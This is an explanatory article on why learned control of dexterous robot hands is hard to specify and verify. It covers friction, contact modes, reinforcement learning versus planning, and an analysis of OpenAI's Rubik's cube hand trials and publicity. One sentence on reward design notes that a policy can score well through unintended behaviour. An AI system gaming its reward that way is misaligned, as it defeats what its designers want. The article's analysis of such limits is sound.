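# Why learned motor control for dexterous robotic hands is hard to specify and verify

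## What it means to control, specify and verify a robot hand

A dexterous robotic hand is a mechanical hand with several jointed fingers that can hold an object and also move it within the grasp, as a person does when turning a key or shifting a pen into writing position. A gripper is simpler and usually has two jaws that open and close. For decades engineers computed the motion of dexterous hands from a model of the physics. Since the late 2010s many research groups have instead trained neural networks to produce the motion, and these networks have managed kinds of manipulation that were difficult with model-based methods. Engineers who compute a motion can identify the assumptions behind it, but a trained network doesn't come with a list of its assumptions. Anyone who wants to use the hand near people or fragile goods therefore needs another way to state what it must do and to check that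 it does it.

### The hand and its control loop

Engineers describe a hand's complexity by its degrees of freedom (DoF), the independent ways in which the mechanism can move. A joint that bends about one axis adds one. An advertised DoF count can be misleading, because many joints have no motor of their own and follow a neighbouring joint through a linkage. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of the field, separates active DoF, which have their own motor, from the total, and cites a widely used hand with 12 DoF, only 6 of them active. The leading commercial designs are converging on 20 to 22 active DoF. Unitree's Dex5-S, with 22, reportedly costs about US$6,500, while the Shadow Dexterous Hand, on sale since 2005 with 20 active DoF and 24 in all, costs more than US$100,000.

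The motors can sit inside the fingers and palm, one per joint, or in the forearm, where they pull on tendons. Tendons keep the hand light and leave room for many joints, but they rub, stretch and go slack, so the same turn of the motor does not always produce the same joint angle. Sensors at the joints measure those angles. Touch sensors in the skin measure pressure or use a small internal camera to film how a soft pad deforms, and ordinary cameras track the object until the fingers block the view. All of these readings are noisy. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI trained a network to turn a block with a Shadow hand. They withheld the fingertip touch readings from the network because the readings varied with air pressure, temperature and the shape of the contact as well as with force.

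A controller repeatedly reads the sensors, computes a motor command and moves the hand. In the OpenAI system, the network ran this loop about 12 times a second. It received the positions of the five fingertips, the position of the block and the rotation still needed to reach the target, and it returned a change in angle, such as ten degrees of bend, for each joint it could drive. A conventional controller underneath ran at about 1,000 cycles a second and pushed the joints towards the resulting angles. More recent systems keep the layers and speed up the top one. In Helix 02, the control system of the humanoid maker Figure, one network sets targets for every finger 200 times a second and a second network runs 1,000 times a second. Pei points out that a hand with a very fast inner loop can still react slowly if perception and communication cause most of the delay.

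A rigid object has six DoF, three of position and three of rotation. Its full state, including velocities, takes at least 12 numbers, according to the *Introduction to Manipulation Notes*, a set of university course notes. A hand with 20 independent joints adds 40 more. The controller drives the 20 joints, but the object has no motors, so the controller can influence its six DoF only where the hand touches it.

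### Planners and policies

A planner searches for a motion by using an explicit physical model, with the shapes, masses and friction of the hand and object, to predict where candidate motions would lead. It keeps a sequence that ends at the goal. *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models* (Pang, Suh et al., 2022) describes a planner that takes on the order of a minute to plan how a hand should turn an object. A policy is a function, here usually a neural network, that maps sensor readings to motor commands. Most of its computing happens during training, and afterward it runs fast enough to issue commands many times a second. An engineer can look in the planner's model for the friction coefficient that a plan relies on, but a policy has no entry for friction, and whatever it has learned about slipping is spread across its weights.

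In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy acts, a scoring rule assigns a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that the total reward rises over many attempts. Andrychowicz and colleagues based the reward at each step on how much the hand had reduced the angle between the block's actual and desired orientation, adding 5 points when the block reached the goal and subtracting 20 when the hand dropped it. Such a reward only approximates what the designer wants, and a policy can sometimes score well by behaving in ways the designer did not intend. Behaviour cloning uses no reward. People demonstrate the task, often by steering the robot hand with a glove or a headset, and training makes the policy reproduce the recorded actions. However, steering 20 joints is slow, and the operator often cannot feel what the robot's fingers touch.

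Deep RL needs millions of samples, far more than researchers can readily collect on a physical hand, so most training for hands takes place in simulation, where a program computes how the hand and object would move. OpenAI's pool of 384 machines generated about two years of simulated experience per hour. The team knew that its simulated hand differed from the real one. The simulation applied torque directly to the joints instead of through tendons, and it treated contacts as rigid, although real ones deform. The difference in a policy's behaviour between simulator and hardware is called the sim-to-real gap.

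In his MIT lecture notes, *Robotic Manipulation*, Tedrake (2020) rates the guaranteed performance of the best model-based control far above anything available for learned control. But he adds that the theory behind those guarantees typically assumes nearly smooth dynamics and simple descriptions of uncertainty, and that manipulation violates both assumptions. He knew of no leading manipulation system whose designers had used rigorous control theory even for the low-level feedback that determines when the robot makes and breaks contact. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from contact itself, whether the hand's controller is model-based or learned.

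### Friction and contact modes

For stiff objects that move slowly, such as pens and mugs, Coulomb's law of friction is the usual model of contact. It splits the force at a contact into a normal part f_n, which presses straight into the surface, and a tangential part f_t, which acts along it. Surfaces can push but never pull, so f_n cannot be negative, and the tangential part obeys

f_t ≤ μ f_n,

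where μ is the friction coefficient of the two materials. The forces that satisfy the inequality form a cone around the normal, the friction cone, with a half-angle of arctan μ, or about 27 degrees for μ = 0.5. If keeping the contact still takes a force inside the cone, the contact sticks. If it takes a force outside, the contact slides or breaks, and during sliding friction stays at its maximum, μ f_n, directed against the motion. A grasp whose cones can together resist any push or twist has force closure, in the textbook term that Modern Robotics' *Grasping and Manipulation* explains.

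Suppose a thumb and one opposing finger hold a glass of water that weighs 3 N (about 300 grams), and the coefficient of friction μ is 0.5. Each digit carries half the weight, 1.5 N, so it must press with at least 3 N. If condensation halves μ to 0.25, the minimum force doubles to 6 N. A hand that keeps pressing with 4 N will then drop the glass, even though its motion has not changed.

The contact mode describes whether the surfaces at each contact are separating, sticking or sliding. *Efficient Contact Mode Enumeration in 3D*, by Huang, Cheng and Mason, gives the force law for each case. A separating contact has no friction force, a sticking contact can have a friction force in any direction along the surface, and a sliding contact has a friction force opposite to the velocity. Each combination of modes therefore has its own equations of motion, and the equations change abruptly when a single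 fingertip begins to slip.

Five fingertips with three modes each give 3^5 = 243 combinations. If a motion lasts ten steps and any combination may follow any other, there are 243^10, or about 7 × 10^23, possible sequences. A computer checking a billion sequences per second would take about 23 million years to check them all.

This rough figure is in some respects too high, because geometry rules out many combinations. The Modern Robotics teaching video *12.1.3. Multiple Contacts* shows a hexagon that touches two fixed obstacles and can shift but not rotate. Only four of the nine conceivable combinations can occur, and a third obstacle in the right place leaves one. *Grasp Stability Analysis with Passive Reactions* (2021) proves that, for a single flat body against fixed surfaces, the number of slip combinations grows only with the square of the number of contacts. *Contact Mode Guided Motion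 Planning for Quasidynamic Dexterous Manipulation in 3D* (2021) reports that one object usually has 50 to 400 modes, few enough for a planner to list.

Unlike fixed surfaces, fingers each move on their own joints. Huang and colleagues found that the number of possible modes can grow exponentially with the DoF of the whole system, even where it grows only polynomially with the number of contacts. They tested their algorithm on a simulated hand with three fingers and a thumb around a football, a system with 17 DoF and 12 contacts. It found all 4,096 (2^12) combinations of touching and separating contacts, so geometry had excluded none, and listing the sliding modes took more than an hour. Treating "sliding" as one mode is also a simplification. A contact in the plane can slide only left or right, but *Dynamic On-Palm Manipulation via Controlled Sliding* (2024) emphasises that in three dimensions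 the possible directions form a continuum. Pang and colleagues cite trillions of modes for a hand that turns an object in three dimensions.

They also discuss why RL copes with so many modes. Training tries many slightly different actions and averages the results, which smooths the sharp boundaries between modes into a slope that the algorithm can follow, and nobody has to list the modes. This smoothing helps in finding a motion but is less help in checking it afterwards, because the real fingertip still either sticks or slips.

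Coulomb's law of friction is also only approximate. Rodriguez (2017) tested contact models based on it in thousands of controlled experiments with a gripper, in which objects slid, pivoted and rolled. The models were effective for first-order reasoning but limited for accurate prediction. An engineer who analyzes every contact mode correctly can therefore still mispredict how the hardware will behave.

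### Four kinds of requirement

A specification is a statement of required behaviour that is precise enough to check a system against. Verification means showing, by proof or by test evidence of stated strength, that the system meets the specification. "The hand puts the glass down carefully" is too vague to be a specification, and turning it into one takes four kinds of requirements.

The outcome is the easiest part to specify. For example, the glass must be upright and at rest on the table within ten seconds, less than a centimetre from a mark. Anyone with a ruler and a clock can check that. Competition tasks often have this form. The dexterous-hand event at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, which Pei describes, included weighing out 20 grams of powder to within half a gram.

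The manner covers everything between start and finish, and here it means that no water spills. A picture of the glass at the end may not show a few drops lost on the way. The designer could replace "no spill" with a limit on tilt, which is simple to measure, but water also slops out of an upright glass that stops suddenly. The designer would therefore also need to limit acceleration, and the right limit depends on how full the glass is. Judging by the outcome alone can mislead. Pei notes that in Labimus, a simulated benchmark in which a robot weighs chemicals, completing the task was not the same as carrying out a valid experiment.

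Limits are bounds that must hold at every instant, whether or not the task succeeds. For example, no fingertip may press with more than 5 N. This takes one line to state, but checking it requires a reliable force measurement. A limit can also conflict with the rest of the specification. The wet glass needs 6 N at each of two contacts, so no controller can hold it with that two-finger grip under a 5 N limit.

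Finally, the specification must state the conditions under which these requirements apply: how heavy, full and slippery the glass is, where it stands, how hard somebody may bump the arm, and, if the policy relies on cameras, how good the light is. With a 3 N glass, two contacts and a 5 N limit, the conditions must include a friction coefficient of at least 0.3, or the specification is impossible to meet. If the conditions are too narrow, the hand may meet the specification and still fail in a real kitchen. The designer has no existing list of conditions to copy, because people can set down greasy and half-frozen glasses but have never written down the range they can manage.

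### Proof, estimate and demonstration

A demonstration shows that a hand can perform a task at least once. Sanctuary AI, for instance, has shown its 21-DoF hydraulic hand turning a cube with only the fingertips. This is a hard skill, but a successful run does not show how many attempts failed before it or what would happen with a heavier cube.

A statistical estimate gives a success rate, with a margin of error, from repeated trials under stated conditions. The margin is wide when trials are few. If a hand sets the glass down properly 20 times out of 20, and the trials are independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Pei finds that papers on dexterous hands typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition, without confidence intervals. An estimate applies only to the conditions tested, so a perfect record with dry glasses is poor evidence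 about wet ones.

A proof covers every case that the conditions allow, including cases nobody has tried. One method is to compute a set that contains every state the system could reach, then show that no state in the set violates the requirement. But the proof applies only to a mathematical model of the hand. If the model has the wrong friction law or leaves out the stretch in a tendon, the real hand may drop the glass even though the proof is valid.

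Verifying one specification can require more than one of these methods. An engineer might be able to prove that the 5 N limit holds if a simple mechanism caps the motor force whatever the policy commands. The same engineer might still have to rely on trials to check for spilled water, because there is no usable model that covers the network, the soft fingertips and the sloshing together.

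## The hand that turned a Rubik's cube

In October 2019 OpenAI released a video of a single Shadow hand turning a scrambled Rubik's cube until it was solved. A conventional algorithm chose which faces to turn, and a neural network trained entirely in simulation moved the fingers. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) describes the system's design and reports the result of every scored trial on the hardware. An engineer can completely specify a solution to the puzzle and check it in a fraction of a second, but OpenAI had no comparable specification for the finger motion.

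### Choosing the face turns

A Rubik's cube has eight corner pieces and twelve edge pieces, which move around six fixed centres. The number of positions it can reach is

8! × 3^7 × (12!/2) × 2^11 ≈ 4.3 × 10^19.

The eight corners can sit in any order. Seven of them can each have any of three twists, which together determine the twist of the eighth. The twelve edges can take half of all orderings, and eleven of them can each be in either of two orientations.

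In any position, each of the cube's six faces can make a quarter-turn in either direction, which gives twelve possible moves. A given move always rearranges the pieces in the same way, so a program with a table of twelve rearrangements can predict the result of any sequence without error and without modeling friction, weight or force. Every position can be solved in 26 quarter-turns or fewer, and only about three positions require all 26.

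A solution is a list of moves. A program can check it by applying the moves in order to the scrambled cube and comparing the result with the solved cube. The check works whether the list came from an algorithm, a neural network or a guess, and passing it amounts to a proof that the solution is correct. According to OpenAI's 2019 website announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand*, the moves in this case came from Kociemba's algorithm. The algorithm first searches for moves that bring the cube into a smaller family of positions solvable with a restricted set of moves, then searches for the moves that solve it from there.

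The hand carried out each move in up to two steps. If the required face was not on top, the fingers first rolled the whole cube over in the palm, which the team called a flip. The fingers then turned the top face by 90 degrees. The network received each flip or rotation as a separate goal, and received the next goal after achieving the current one.

The solver models each face as either turned or not turned, but a real face can stop at 80 degrees, and a face too far out of line locks the faces next to it. The team therefore needed tolerances. When generating training goals, it treated the cube as aligned only if all six faces were within 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) of a straight position.

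### Moving the fingers

OpenAI started the project in May 2017 and had a simulated hand solving a simulated cube by July. The physical hand did not solve a real cube until October 2019. VentureBeat's *AI researchers test a robot's dexterity by handing it a Rubik's cube* describes a system from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong that also paired a solver with a learned operator. It succeeded in 90.3 per cent of 1,400 trials, all in simulation and with a smaller cube.

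The team had no exact model of the real cube. Its simulated cube had 26 small blocks with 66 degrees of freedom between them, enough to represent a cube stuck halfway through a turn. Sharp-edged blocks tolerated too little misalignment, so the team bevelled the edges by 1.425 mm. It calibrated the dynamics only roughly, to get a plausible starting point.

The policy also received only part of the state. As in the block-turning system, its inputs described the fingertips, the object and the target. They also included the angles of the cube's faces, for a total of 54 numbers, but not velocities, contact forces or the hand's joint angles. In simulation, the team added noise to the measured quantities to imitate real sensors. A second network, needed only during training to estimate future reward, received the exact simulated values, including 170 positions and orientations and 168 velocities.

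On the robot, a separate vision network estimated the cube's position and orientation using three cameras. On real images, the best vision model had average errors of 7.5 degrees in orientation, 6 mm in position and 14 degrees in the angle of the top face. The fingers and palm hide much of the cube, and a standard cube looks the same after its centre pieces have turned by 90 degrees. The team either cut a corner out of each centre sticker so that the cameras could distinguish the angles, or used a Giiker cube, a commercial model with built-in electronic sensors, which it rebuilt to measure the face angles more finely.

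From its 54 inputs, the policy chose one of 11 changes in angle for each of 20 joints. That makes 11^20 possible commands at every step, about 15 times the number of positions of the cube. The main difficulty, though, is that the policy cannot predict exactly what a command will do. The solver also has an enormous number of possibilities, but it can predict the result of each move exactly.

The reward also only partly defined good finger motion. The team kept the reward terms of its block-turning hand, which scored progress towards the goal at each step, added 5 for reaching it and subtracted 20 for a drop. Progress is the change in distance to the goal, so when the steps for one goal are added up, only the starting and final distances count. Two motions that begin and finish in the same state therefore earn the same total, however different they are in between. The only exception is that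 later rewards are discounted by 0.2 per cent per step, so a goal is worth about 18 per cent less if the hand reaches it eight seconds later. The reward has no term for how hard the fingers press, how much they wear the tendons or whether they scrape the stickers. Tendons did break, and the team built a system to detect breakages as they happened.

The reward of 5 for reaching a goal and the penalty of 20 for a drop also implicitly set how much risk of a drop was acceptable. Considered alone, an attempt that ends in either success or a drop has a positive expected reward only if it succeeds more than 80 per cent of the time. The real threshold is higher, because a drop also ended the episode and so removed the chance to reach more goals, up to a maximum of 50. A hand that handled wine glasses would presumably need a different ratio, which a designer would have to find by experiment.

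A single set of readings does not show how heavy or slippery the cube is, so the team gave the policy a memory, a layer of 1,024 long short-term memory (LSTM) units that carries information from one step to the next. In 10,000 simulated trials, flips settled at about 4 seconds each, about 1.6 seconds faster than the first flip of a trial. When the team erased the memory partway through, the next flips slowed down and then sped up again. The team also trained a small network to predict the cube's size and mass from the memory. Within seconds, it correctly classified the cube as larger or smaller than average in over 80 per cent of cases, but its predictions of mass were little better than chance.

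The policy is harder to check because it has memory. Its weights stay fixed after training, but its commands depend on what has happened so far in the trial, so it can send different commands to the same hand in the same pose with the same cube. A test that always starts with an empty memory covers only part of the policy's behaviour.

Training ran for several months on 64 GPUs and 29,440 CPU cores and used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. Meanwhile, the team improved the simulator, the training method and the network. When it changed the network's architecture, it trained the new version to copy the old one to avoid losing weeks of progress. The final policy therefore resulted from a long series of adjustments that another laboratory could not easily repeat.

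### Domain randomisation and its automatic form

Domain randomisation means training in many versions of a simulator, each with different physics or images, so that the result does not depend on any one version being right. The effect was most obvious in the vision network. Without randomisation, the error in the cube's orientation was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones, too large to be useful. With randomisation, the error was 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

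The designer still has to choose how widely to vary each parameter. If the ranges are too narrow, the policy fails on the real robot, and if they are too wide, the task becomes too hard to learn. Automatic domain randomisation (ADR), which OpenAI introduced in its work on the cube, adjusts the ranges during training. Each parameter starts at a single value based on measurements of the robot and then gets lower and upper limits. The cube's size, for example, starts at 57 mm.

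The algorithm picks a parameter and one of its limits at random, such as the upper limit for cube size. It sets up a simulated cube of exactly that size, draws all the other parameters from within their current ranges, and counts how many goals the policy reaches. After 240 runs at the same limit, it averages the counts. If the average is 20 goals or more, the algorithm moves the limit outwards by one small step. If the average is 10 or fewer, it moves the limit inwards. Otherwise, it leaves the limit unchanged. Ordinary training continues alongside, with every parameter drawn from the current ranges, so the task gets harder as the policy improves.

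For the size of the cube, one step is about 0.3 per cent, or less than 0.2 mm. By the end of training the range had grown to between 49 and 66 mm, a net movement of about 50 steps at each end, which takes at least 12,000 test runs per limit. Gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, and the mass of the cube from 36 to 158 grams. The team summarised the breadth of all d ranges in one number, the average logarithm of their widths:

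H = (1/d) Σ log(upper limit − lower limit).

H was 0.479 for the most heavily trained cube policy and at most −0.569 for a policy trained with manually set ranges. The typical range was therefore almost three times as wide for the most heavily trained policy.

These final ranges resemble the list of conditions a specification needs, but they guarantee much less. A limit moves outwards when the policy averages 20 goals out of 50, so the policy may still fail often at that limit. The algorithm also tests only one parameter at its limit at a time, so the policy may rarely encounter a cube that is very large, very heavy and very slippery at once.

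The ranges also cover only what the simulator can represent. Irpan, a robotics researcher who reviewed the project on his blog, compares this to simulating two magnets without electromagnetism, where varying friction or mass would never make them move correctly. The team tried to allow for missing physics by having a network with random weights disturb the joints and push the cube during training. This worked better than using a network trained to be an opponent, which the team attributed to the greater variety of the random network's disturbances.

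A better simulator helped too. On a simplified cube with only two movable faces, a policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 rotations over ten real trials. After the team modelled the tendons more accurately and recalibrated the joints, the average rose to 14.3. These figures at least partly support Irpan's conclusion that randomisation reduces the work of building a simulator but doesn't remove it, and that much of the progress on the cube came from the simulator.

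OpenAI also compared the two kinds of randomisation on its older task of turning a plain block, where a perfect score was 50 goals in a row. With equal training, the policy with hand-set ranges averaged 42.5 goals in simulation and the ADR policy averaged 40.5. On the real hand they averaged 2.7 and 13.3 over ten trials each, so anyone choosing by simulated score would have picked the worse policy. Results on hardware also changed over time. OpenAI's block policy averaged 18.8 goals in 2018, but when the team ran the same policy again in 2019 it averaged 4.0, presumably because the robot and its set-up had changed.

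### Ten trials on the hardware

To score the cube policies, the team started each trial with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it. Scrambling takes the same kinds of moves as solving, and a solved cube is easier for people to set up correctly ten times. All trials used the same randomly generated sequence of 26 rotations, which also required 17 flips, so a full scramble took 43 successes. If the hand got that far, it began to reverse the sequence, up to a maximum of 50 successes in total. A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or failed to reach a goal within 128 seconds.

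| Policy | Source of the face angles | Mean successes | Trials reaching 15 rotations | Trials reaching 26 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, months of training | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ADR, months, widest ranges | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
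| The same policy | Cameras only | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The success rates of 60 per cent and 20 per cent that OpenAI announced come from the fourth row. Both are from the same ten trials, of which 60 per cent reached the halfway mark of 22 successes and 20 per cent reached the end. In those trials, cameras tracked the cube's position and orientation, and sensors inside the cube measured its face angles. When cameras measured the face angles as well, the rates fell to 20 per cent and zero.

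With only ten trials, small differences matter. The scores were 50, 50, 42, 24, 22, 22, 21, 19, 13 and 5. Two trials reached the halfway mark exactly, so a mark one step later would have lowered the success rate there from 60 per cent to 40. One trial stopped a single rotation short of the full scramble. The first two rows of the table also show that ADR alone did not produce the headline result. With equal training, it raised the mean by two successes, and the large improvement came with months of further work at a larger scale.

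The 60 per cent figure may also overstate how often the hand would solve an ordinary shuffled cube. There are about 5 × 10^15 sequences of up to 15 quarter-turns in which no turn immediately undoes the one before, and the cube has 4.3 × 10^19 positions, so fewer than one position in 8,000 can be within 15 turns of the solution. A well-mixed cube will nearly always need 16 to 25. Four of the ten trials reached 16 rotations, and three reached 17 or more, so a fairer estimate from these trials would be something like 30 or 40 per cent, if the one sequence tested is representative.

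If every rotation succeeded independently with the same probability p, a sequence of n rotations would succeed with probability p^n. A success rate of 60 per cent at 15 rotations then gives p = 0.6^(1/15), or about 0.97, and 20 per cent at 26 rotations gives p = 0.2^(1/26), or about 0.94. Both figures count a failed flip as a failure of the rotation that would have followed. At the first rate, all 26 rotations would have succeeded in about 41 per cent of trials, rather than 20 per cent, but ten trials are too few to rule out chance. The later discussion of repeated trials covers how many would be enough.

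There are better reasons to doubt that the steps in a trial are independent. In simulation the policy failed more often on the first few flips, before its memory held much information about the cube, and the team noticed the same tendency on the robot. The hand also seemed more likely to drop the cube after being stuck on a difficult rotation for a while. It sometimes turned the wrong face, but then turned it back and carried on. Of the eight trials that fell short of 50 successes, five ended between the 19th and the 24th. Every trial followed the same sequence, so that part of it may have been difficult, or the clustering may be a coincidence.

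### Gloves, straps and a stuffed giraffe

The team also interfered with the hand while it worked. They put a rubber glove on it, which changed the friction and the shape of the fingers, and tied fingers together with straps. They covered the hand and cube with a blanket and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy had not been trained on any of these specific disturbances. Akkaya and colleagues report that it still managed "multiple" flips and rotations under all of them, but say they did not quantify the experiments. In its announcement, OpenAI made the stronger claim that the robot could perform "most" flips and rotations, though not at its best level.

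These demonstrations are evidence that the policy corrected its motion as it went, since a pre-computed sequence of finger movements would probably have failed as soon as two fingers were tied together. But without a count of attempts, nobody can say how much the glove lowered the success rate, or whether a thicker glove or a harder push would have stopped the hand altogether. The undisturbed hand completed only two full scrambles in ten, so a decline in that score would be hard to measure. A proper estimate would need a fixed glove material or a measured push, repeated trials with and without it, and a score such as the number of successes before failure.

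The team reported numbers only for the simulated version of this test. It ran 10,000 trials in which it disabled a random joint after the tenth flip. The failure rate jumped, then gradually fell as the policy adjusted, but it did not return to the level of an intact hand. This is good evidence that the policy could adapt to simulated damage, but weaker evidence that it could adapt to a real broken tendon, which may also rub or pull on its neighbours.

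### Solving or manipulating

OpenAI's launch message on Twitter began "We've trained an AI system to solve the Rubik's Cube" (quoted in Boykis, 2019, *I spent $1 billion and all I got was a Rubik's cube*). Many readers thought this meant a neural network had worked out the solution. Gary Marcus, then chief executive of Robust AI, called the announcement misleading and published a point-by-point comparison of what OpenAI implied with what it had done. The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed has the AI community at war* recounts the argument that followed. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University found the research interesting but objected to "weapons-grade press releases" as the main way of spreading it.

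Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he was surprised and saddened by "bad faith criticism". Marcus answered that he was stating facts. OpenAI's announcement contains a more substantive defence. In it, OpenAI says that Kociemba's algorithm picks the solution steps, and explains in a footnote that the team concentrated on perception and dexterous manipulation because these are still difficult for machines. Liang and Kurenkov, in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, also point out that both the paper and the announcement disclosed the use of a solver. They add that OpenAI tends to brief journalists before most researchers can see the work, so the first articles appear on the day of release.

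OpenAI disclosed that a solver chose the face turns, but the title and the video gave the impression that the network did. Irpan quotes the video's narrator as saying, "We don't tell it how the hand needs to move the cube", with no mention of a solver. He thinks OpenAI acted in good faith and simplified too much. He also considers the question unimportant for robotics because a solver makes none of the manipulation easier, and he is right about that. If the network had learned to choose the face turns, it would have solved a problem that already had a solution, and the hand would have dropped the cube just as often.

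In MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube after creating its own training regime*, Leslie Kaelbling of MIT says she would not have imagined that the transfer from simulation behind the 2018 block-turning result could work. Peter Welinder of OpenAI conceded in Scholastic's *Robot vs. Rubik's Cube* that solving the puzzle is "not very useful" but called it a step towards robots that can do many tasks. The cube policy could do only one task, and *Cube Controversy*, a short account of the dispute, also records this objection.

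The charge that the publicity obscured the failure rate is harder to support as stated. The announcement gives the success rates, 60 and 20 per cent, near the top and explains further down what counted as a failure. But the launch message quoted above gives no success rate, and people who saw only that or the video could easily have assumed that the hand usually succeeded.

Irpan's main complaint was about the sensors. He could not find any statement in the announcement that the 60 per cent figure depended on a cube with electronics inside, and before reading the paper he had assumed that the system used only cameras. The announcement does list the sensor cube, but among the prototypes used on the way to a regular one. VentureBeat's *OpenAI teaches a robotic hand to solve a Rubik's cube* mentioned the sensor cube on the day of the launch. For readers who want to know what the hand could do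 with a shop-bought cube, this omission matters more than the solver, because with cameras alone, and a notch in each centre sticker, the hand never completed the full sequence in ten trials.

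## Rotating a cube by planning instead of learning

OpenAI trained a network to move the fingers because it had no exact model of the hand and the cube. Other groups have tested how well a planner can do with an inexact model and no training, usually on a simpler task. A computer picks a target orientation for a plain cube resting in the hand, the fingers have to turn the cube to match it without dropping it, and the computer then picks another target. Learned policies and planners have both done this on real hands under nearly the same scoring rules, so their results are easier to compare than most in this field.

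### What a grasp certificate covers

The most settled part of model-based theory concerns holding an object still. Suppose the fingers touch an object at points p_1 to p_k, and finger i applies a force f_i. Each force also has a turning effect, the torque p_i × f_i. Engineers combine the two into a wrench, a list of six numbers, three for force and three for torque. A grasp has force closure if, for every outside wrench w, there are finger forces f_i within the friction cones such that

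Σ (f_i, p_i × f_i) = −w.

The definition assumes that the fingers are strong enough to apply these forces.

A two-finger grasp on a flat object has force closure if the straight line between the contacts lies inside both friction cones, which can be checked with a ruler and a protractor. In three dimensions, the fingertips must also be soft, because two hard points cannot stop an object from spinning about the line between them.

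Suppose the line between the contacts lies 20 degrees off the surface normal at each one, as it does when two fingers press on parallel faces but not directly opposite each other. If the fingers squeeze along this line with force F, each contact carries F cos 20° into the surface and F sin 20° along it. The ratio of the sideways force to the inward force is tan 20°, or 0.36. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the half-angle of the friction cone is 26.6 degrees and the grasp holds. With a coefficient of 0.3, the half-angle is only 16.7 degrees, so the line falls outside the cone and the fingers slip. Pressing harder could help the hand with the wet glass, but here both parts of the force would grow together, so the hand would have to move a finger.

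A grasp either has force closure or doesn't, so force closure cannot distinguish a secure grasp from one that barely holds. In 1992 Ferrari and Canny proposed measuring how secure a grasp is by the radius of the largest ball, centered at zero, that fits inside the set of wrenches the fingers can produce with a fixed limit on their total normal force. The fingers can resist any disturbance smaller than this radius, in any direction.

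Suppose the two fingers press with 10 N in total and the friction coefficient is 0.5. If they are directly opposite each other, the radius is 3.3 N (dividing torques by half the distance between the fingers converts them to newtons). If the line between them is 20 degrees off the normals, the radius falls to 0.9 N. At a coefficient of 0.3, the radius is 2.1 N for the opposite fingers and zero for the tilted grasp, which no longer has force closure.

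The force closure calculation is exact, but it uses an estimated friction coefficient. If an engineer enters 0.5 when the true value is 0.35, a grasp can pass the check and still slip. Force closure also shows only that suitable finger forces exist, and the controller still has to find and apply them.

Planning the grasp can still help on real hardware. *Benchmarking Structured Policies and Policy Optimization for Real-World Dexterous Object Manipulation* (2021) compared several ways of choosing where a real robot's fingers should hold a cube. It reports that when the cube started far from its target orientation, a planned grasp lowered the drop rate with all three controllers tested.

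Too much friction can make a cube harder to rotate, even though in grasp analysis more friction is always better because it widens the friction cones. In *DeXtreme*, NVIDIA researchers Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to rotate a cube with the Allegro Hand, which has four fingers and 16 motors. They report that tape on the palm added so much friction that the cube no longer slid smoothly, and the fingers then pushed aggressively at the stuck cube. The team removed the tape from the palm but kept it on the sides of the fingers.

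### Smoothing the moment of contact

To turn a cube through a large angle, the fingers have to let go and take hold again several times. A whole hand has far too many contact modes for a planner to try every sequence, so the planner needs some other guide. In smooth problems the gradient is that guide, because it shows how the outcome would change if each finger moved slightly differently. Contact spoils this. If a fingertip is d = 2 mm short of the cube and the planner commands it to move forward by u, the cube moves by

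f(u) = max(0, u − d).

When the finger motion u is less than 2 mm, the gradient is zero, so the planner cannot use it to find that a longer push would help. As soon as u exceeds 2 mm, the cube moves one millimetre for every further millimetre of finger motion.

Pang and colleagues plan with a smoothed model, in which the outcome is an average over many slightly disturbed commands. If the disturbances follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with scale s, the average is

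f_s(u) = s log(1 + e^((u − d)/s)),

which bends gradually where f has a corner. With s = 1 mm, the gradient at u = 0 is 1/(1 + e^2), or 0.12. In the smoothed model, then, the fingertip already moves the cube by 0.12 mm per millimetre from 2 mm away, as if a weak force reached across the gap. The planner can follow this slope until the finger makes contact.

RL gets a similar average by trying random actions. A model-based planner can also change the contact equations, replacing the hard rule that bodies cannot overlap with a penalty that rises steeply as they get closer. Pang and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent for simple systems. Changing the equations took one evaluation, compared with 100 samples for averaging, and ran two to three times faster on their computer. When they planned a rotation for the Allegro hand, smoothing gave much better results than exact gradients.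 Exact gradients also worked well on a simpler flat hand, which needed few changes of contact.

Gradients only help with nearby goals, so the team combined them with a global search method, the rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT). The tree starts with the current positions of the hand and object. In each round, the planner picks a random position for the object and looks for the point in the tree from which the fingers could most easily push the object there. It doesn't go by distance alone, because the object may be a millimetre from a position the fingers cannot push it into. The planner then uses the smoothed model to choose a finger motion and the original model to compute where that motion leads, so the finished plan does not rely on forces that act across a gap.

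The plan relies on other simplifications. The model discards all momentum at every step, which Pang and colleagues found accurate only for heavily damped motion in which friction dominates. The planner changes the hand's grip by replacing one finger position with another, as if the fingers had jumped. This is harmless while the palm supports the object, but a downward-facing hand would drop it. The hardware example at the start of the team's paper is a pair of robot arms turning a bucket, a system that is easier to model than a hand with many small joints.

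Andrychowicz and colleagues objected in 2018 that planners need exact models of the hand and object, and that the robot then typically carries out the plan without feedback, so an error in the model leads to failure. One solution is to build a hand that tolerates errors. *In-Hand Cube Reconfiguration* (2023) describes a soft robotic hand whose fingers form walls and ledges while gravity moves the cube. A planner combines a few such movements to reach any of the 24 orientations in which the cube's faces line up with the axes, and the hand carries them out without feedback. The soft fingers make up for small errors, but the method does not obviously extend to orientations between those 24.

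### Planning again many times a second

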